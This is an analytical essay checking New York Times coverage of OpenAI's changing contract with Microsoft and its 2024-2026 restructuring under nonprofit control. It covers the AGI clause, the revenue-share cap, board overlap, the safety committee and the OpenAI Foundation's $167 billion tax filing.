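Other newspapers led the coverage of the next stage. The Financial Times reported in December 2024 that OpenAI was discussing whether to drop the clause to secure more investment from Microsoft, according to The Decoder. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that the companies disagreed over computing power, access to models and AGI. Altman expected humanlike AI soon, while Nadella had called such milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI-Microsoft Alliance Fractures as AI Titans Chart Separate Paths*. In June the Journal reported that OpenAI was considering an antitrust complaint against Microsoft, its largest backer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft increasingly mistrust each other as tensions rise*.

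By then each company could block something the other badly wanted. The Decoder reported that OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and that Microsoft withheld it while OpenAI refused to drop the clause. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank also depended on OpenAI finishing the restructuring by the end of 2025, according to filings GeekWire examined.

The companies also disagreed about what OpenAI was worth, which affected the size of Microsoft's stake. Microsoft's bankers at Morgan Stanley put the value at $122 billion to $177 billion, and OpenAI's at Goldman Sachs put it at $353 billion. A preliminary agreement in September 2025 gave Microsoft 32.5 percent, which new investment diluted to about 27 percent by the time the deal closed on 28 October. The stake was then worth about $135 billion. The deal also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns.

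Six months later the companies changed the contract again. The main terms developed like this:

| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | No role in the announced terms |
| Microsoft's licence | To 2030, or until AGI | To 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
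| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | 20 percent | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | Same percentage to 2030, up to a total cap |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft was the exclusive supplier and later had a right of first refusal | No right of first refusal; OpenAI buys another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services | OpenAI may sell its products on any cloud, but they normally launch first on Microsoft's |

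Fortune (2025) wrote that Microsoft had won significant concessions in October 2025. This was true on AGI, since OpenAI could no longer cut Microsoft off from its models by declaring that it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft was free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. But OpenAI got its restructuring and the freedom to buy computing power from other companies. Six days later it signed a $38 billion, seven-year deal with Amazon's cloud business.

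The October deal weakened the AGI clause without removing it. A verified declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though the research access would end in 2030 anyway. OpenAI therefore still had a financial reason to declare AGI early, so it mattered that outside experts would check the claim. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) did not say who would choose them.

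On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement the same day to reassure people that their own deal was intact. They said that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive and that the revenue share, the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. This was presumably true at the time, but it stopped being true two months later.

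The April announcement never mentions AGI. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge reported that the companies had removed it. OpenAI could no longer end its payments early by reaching AGI, and Microsoft gave up the chance to keep collecting them until AGI arrived. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share.

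Metz and Weise covered the change for the Times that day, but their article did not mention that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were capped and would end in 2030. The companies' short announcement included both terms. Two weeks later, The Information reported that the cap was $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). The Information calculated that OpenAI might have paid Microsoft as much as $135 billion through 2030 without a cap, so it stood to save $97 billion. At a rate of 20 percent, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of sales.

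Metz and Weise could not have been expected to know the size of the cap that day, but they should have told readers there was one. The omission is odd because the Times had reported in 2024 that OpenAI was trying to get out of expensive terms with Microsoft, and the cap was the clearest sign yet that it had succeeded.

### Which claims of 2024 held up

The claim that Nadella was shocked seems well supported. Murati called Microsoft only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, and Scott wrote that weekend that she "sounded like she had been run over by a truck". Nadella later confirmed under oath that Microsoft had calculated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost it roughly $25 billion. The company's reluctance to invest billions more also fits later reporting, since TechCentral.ie still put Microsoft's total investment at $13 billion in May 2026.

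The article is less convincing about why Microsoft hedged. It reported that Microsoft had started to hedge its bet since the firing, which makes the firing sound like the cause, but Nadella was worried much earlier, and the firing probably made that worry urgent. In April 2022, while Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion, he wrote in an email that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. (IBM had made Microsoft's fortune in the 1980s by using Microsoft's software on personal computers.) The email came out at the trial in May 2026, where Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and had wanted to keep building its own knowledge, GeekWire reported.

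Nadella's testimony also gives Microsoft's side of the argument over computing power, which was missing from the complaints in the 2024 article. He said Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. Windows Central's *There are people inside both companies that hate this thing* reports that Hood, the chief financial officer, feared that meeting all of OpenAI's demands could leave Microsoft with servers that never turned a profit. OpenAI's employees may well have had too few computers, but that doesn't mean Microsoft was being stingy.

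The Times deserves credit for explaining the importance of the Oracle exception, which was an early sign that Microsoft would loosen its contract with OpenAI. Microsoft allowed that one exception in June 2024, and less than two years later it let OpenAI sell its products on any cloud.

The cost forecast was out of date within about a year. By the autumn of 2025, OpenAI planned to spend $115 billion before it expected to turn a profit in 2029, which was $80 billion more than it had first projected. Microsoft's accounts suggest that computing costs have also grown much faster than OpenAI predicted in the documents. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. That is a rate of $40 billion a year, already above the $37.5 billion that OpenAI had expected to spend on all its computing in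 2029. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since Microsoft's probably includes the revenue share but leaves out everything OpenAI pays to Oracle, Amazon and other suppliers. The Times accurately reported what OpenAI expected in 2024, but OpenAI had badly underestimated its spending.

Microsoft has also made progress on its plan to replace OpenAI's services. *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that he told staff in October 2026 that Microsoft had trained a model that outperformed OpenAI's flagship with a quarter of the computing power. An executive's praise of his own team to his own employees is weak evidence that the model is better, but it is good evidence that Microsoft is now competing directly with its partner, as two anonymous sources had told the Times it intended to.

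"Fraying" describes the exclusive contract and the trust between the companies, but not the money Microsoft made from OpenAI. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and that OpenAI owed it another $6 billion at the end of that year. In the following quarter OpenAI accounted for about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, more than Xbox or search and advertising. In January 2023 Microsoft's president had told its board to expect a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment. By May 2026 the stake alone was worth $228 billion.

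## What did the Times report about OpenAI's attempt to leave nonprofit control?

Besides Microsoft, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could hold up OpenAI's restructuring, because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California and both officials supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general also represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". The two officials forced large changes to the plan between December 2024 and October 2025. The Times's 2025 headlines reported the main developments correctly, but its latest article describes the outcome in words that fit the abandoned plan better than what actually happened.

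### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares and spend its money on charity in fields such as health care, education and science. Its board, which had been able to fire Altman, would have overseen a minority shareholding.

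OpenAI argued that it needed to restructure to raise enough money. In 2019 it had expected to raise about $10 billion to build AGI, but by 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let its board directly consider the interests of the people financing it, a restriction the structure was designed to impose.

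According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the conversion, eleven weeks before OpenAI set out its plan.

### What OpenAI took back in May 2025

The Times reported the change on 5 May 2025 under the headline "OpenAI Backtracks on Plans to Drop Nonprofit Control". OpenAI avoided words like "backtrack". OpenAI (2025) called the change "an updated plan", and Altman told employees that the nonprofit controlled the for-profit and would continue to do so: "That will not change." Readers who had missed the December post would hardly have known that OpenAI was reversing a plan.

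The Times's verb was the accurate one, since Jennings's office later confirmed that the original proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and that OpenAI dropped it after "engagement and prompting" by her and her California colleague, Rob Bonta. Fortune (2025) also wrote that OpenAI was "reversing course".

But OpenAI backtracked only on control. Under the 2019 design, the nonprofit also had a right to all profits above the investors' caps. Altman announced in his letter that the caps would end and everyone would hold ordinary stock instead.

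An example with invented figures shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Suppose the caps would have let investors and employees take out $1 trillion in total, leaving aside any small stake the nonprofit held itself. If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets nothing under the old rules and $260 billion with the 26 percent shareholding it later received. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $4 trillion under the old rules and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. In this example, the nonprofit does better under the new rules only if the total payout is below about $1.35 trillion. If OpenAI becomes as rich as Altman imagined in the Times's 2023 profile, the nonprofit will get far less than it would have under the old rules. Outsiders can't work out the real break-even point because OpenAI has not published the caps.

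Altman justified removing the caps by saying they made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is not very convincing, because if competition were sure to keep profits below the caps, the caps would cost investors nothing and nobody would need to remove them. The December argument, that ordinary shares make it easier to raise money, is stronger.

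### What changed in October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, compares the result with the old structure and the 2024 plan. These are the main differences:

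| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the company's directors and can veto decisions on safety and security |
| Directors' duty | Mission before profit | Balance the mission against shareholders' interests | Mission alone on safety and security, otherwise a balance |
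| Nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |

The foundation owns about a quarter of the company but controls it through a special class of share, Class N common stock. As the holder of this stock, the foundation alone appoints the company's directors. The company also needs the foundation's approval for any change to its mission, any sale of the company and most new shares that carry a vote on directors. The California Attorney General (2025) wrote these powers into a memorandum that OpenAI signed on 27 October. The foundation's board may give up the Class N stock. It would have to notify California at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control, which gives the state time to go to court but no veto.

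Both states also set conditions on safety. When the company's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

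Some newspapers overstated the states' support for the plan. Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) reported that Jennings had approved it, but she had only issued a statement of no objection. California's promise not to object depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told the state, including its claim that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit.

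### Is the nonprofit really in control?

The Times's headline that day was "OpenAI Restructures to Become a More Traditional For-Profit Company". Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote the same day in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that "the nonprofit remains in control of the for-profit". Both statements are true. OpenAI is more traditional than it was because it has ordinary shares and no profit caps, and Fortune (2025) used almost the same phrase as the Times. Taylor was describing who appoints the directors, and in that respect OpenAI still differs from an ordinary company.

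According to Newser's *OpenAI Says For-Profit Restructuring Is Complete* (2025), the Times described a public benefit corporation as a for-profit structure that pledges to balance profit with social good. This is a fair definition of the type, which Anthropic also uses, but it understates the limits on OpenAI's version, whose directors may not balance profit against social good on safety matters.

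Critics think the headline was closer to the truth than Taylor was. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory because there is no evidence" of it ever imposing its values on the business. Altman's dismissal in November 2023 is a counterexample, but it lasted only five days. The restructuring also supports Weissman, because OpenAI's own board proposed giving up control in December 2024 and changed course only after two state officials stepped in.

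The other objection is about the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's. In May 2025 reporters learned on a call that the same people would probably make up both boards at first, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Reverses Course, Says Its Nonprofit Will Continue to Control Business*. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight foundation directors, including Altman, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. For the foundation to replace the company's directors, most of its own directors would have to vote themselves off the company's board.

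OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This has some merit, because directors who know little about a company supervise it badly, as OpenAI's board learned from experience before 2023. But Kolter's position shows that a director can get the information without a seat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain raises the problem of divided loyalty, since the same person must put the mission first at one meeting and weigh it against shareholders' interests at the next. The states' remedy was annual training on the directors' duties, which seems modest.

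Not For Private Gain also found a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. This is a small threat for now because the foundation holds 26 percent of the shares. Its opponents would need about 90 percent of the rest, which they could not reach without Microsoft.

The overlap between the two boards has since shrunk slightly. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026, but in September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano only to its own board and safety committee. He is a non-voting observer at the company. If nobody has left, nine of the foundation's eleven directors now also sit on the company's board.

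Christiano is an unusual choice for a board that only wants to approve things. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and has since advised the US government on testing advanced models. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, so his appointment doesn't show that the committee works.

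It also isn't clear that the appointment meets California's terms. Delaware asked that, within a year, the foundation have at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the company's board, and Christiano is the second. California asked for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter, where NFP means the nonprofit. If "current" refers to October 2025, when OpenAI signed, another director who was on the nonprofit's board at that time had to give up a company seat by late October 2026. A new director with Christiano's expertise is arguably worth more to the foundation than moving an existing director off the company's board, and Not For Private Gain had asked for that kind of appointment.

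### Musk's lawsuit

In a $150 billion suit, Elon Musk asked a court to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. According to a December 2024 post by OpenAI, donors gave it $137 million in cash in its early years, and less than a third of that came from Musk.

A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The headline is accurate but easy to misread as a verdict in favour of the restructuring. The attorneys general had not settled the matter either, and California's memorandum expressly leaves other lawsuits unaffected. The testimony and contracts made public at the trial are more useful than the verdict for checking the Times's reporting.

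### A "stand-alone nonprofit" with $167 billion

On 1 December 2026 the Times reported on a tax filing it had obtained, the OpenAI Foundation's first since the restructuring. In the article's opening, reproduced on Slashdot, the Times wrote that OpenAI had changed its structure "to become a for-profit entity", and that its leaders said this would make the foundation "a stand-alone nonprofit".

This is the weakest wording in the Times's coverage of the restructuring. OpenAI's business had been a for-profit company since 2019, as the Times itself reported in July of that year. OpenAI also did not create the foundation in 2025. The leaders' promise of one of the world's "most well-resourced philanthropic organizations" comes from *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, in which Taylor (2025) wrote that the "existing OpenAI nonprofit" would control the new corporation. The article also reports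 that the foundation entered 2025 with about $14 million, which would be impossible for a body created that October. The tax return for 2024, in the name of "OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc", confirms that figure, with net assets of $14,048,303.

The Times's opening calls the foundation "stand-alone" without mentioning that it controls the company, which would have taken only a clause. There is some basis for the term, since the foundation has hired staff, makes its own grants and calls itself "a separate nonprofit organization". But the foundation mentions its control of the company in the same sentence, and "stand-alone" would have suited the plan of December 2024 much better. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), a short item on the same filing, mentions the foundation's control in its first sentence.

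The Times's numbers are better supported. The total of $167 billion consists of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. At the closing in October 2025, the foundation's 26 percent stake was worth $130 billion, which valued the whole company at $500 billion. If the foundation still held 26 percent at the end of December, its $140.2 billion in equity valued the company at about $539 billion. The Times added that the stake had almost certainly gained value in 2026, which is a safe inference. Microsoft's slightly larger stake was worth $228 billion by May, which would put the foundation's at about $220 billion if the foundation had sold nothing.

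The $26.8 billion is much more speculative. These rights are presumably the warrant that the foundation received in the restructuring, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Starting from $500 billion, OpenAI would have to be worth over $5 trillion. If the price falls short, the warrant pays nothing. Not For Private Gain had complained in November 2025 that outsiders couldn't value the warrant, so the filing's estimate is new information. The group also pointed out that the foundation profits from fast growth through the warrant but is also supposed to stop unsafe releases.

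None of the $167 billion is cash. To spend it, the foundation has to sell shares, borrow against them or receive dividends. This largely explains why its 2025 grants came to only about $41 million, or 0.02 percent of its year-end assets. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the foundation got its new stake only two months before the year ended. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) had already reported the grants a year earlier. In January, the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), an article about doubts over the foundation's independence, had already called it the largest nonprofit in the country.

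Spending has since picked up. A Chinese report on the filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), says the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars. In October 2025, the foundation had promised $25 billion for health and protection against AI's risks, without a timetable. If it raised the full $25 billion by selling shares at their end-of-2025 value, it would sell about 18 percent of its equity.

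A stock market listing would make such sales easier. Quartz (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was moving toward a potential listing when it appointed Vélez and Vince. EconoTimes has since reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier. That is awkward for a company preparing to sell shares and for a charity whose wealth depends on their price. A listing would not by itself change who appoints the directors, because the Class N stock carries that right. But the foundation's ordinary shares help protect those directors from a two-thirds vote, and each one it sells to pay for grants weakens that protection slightly.
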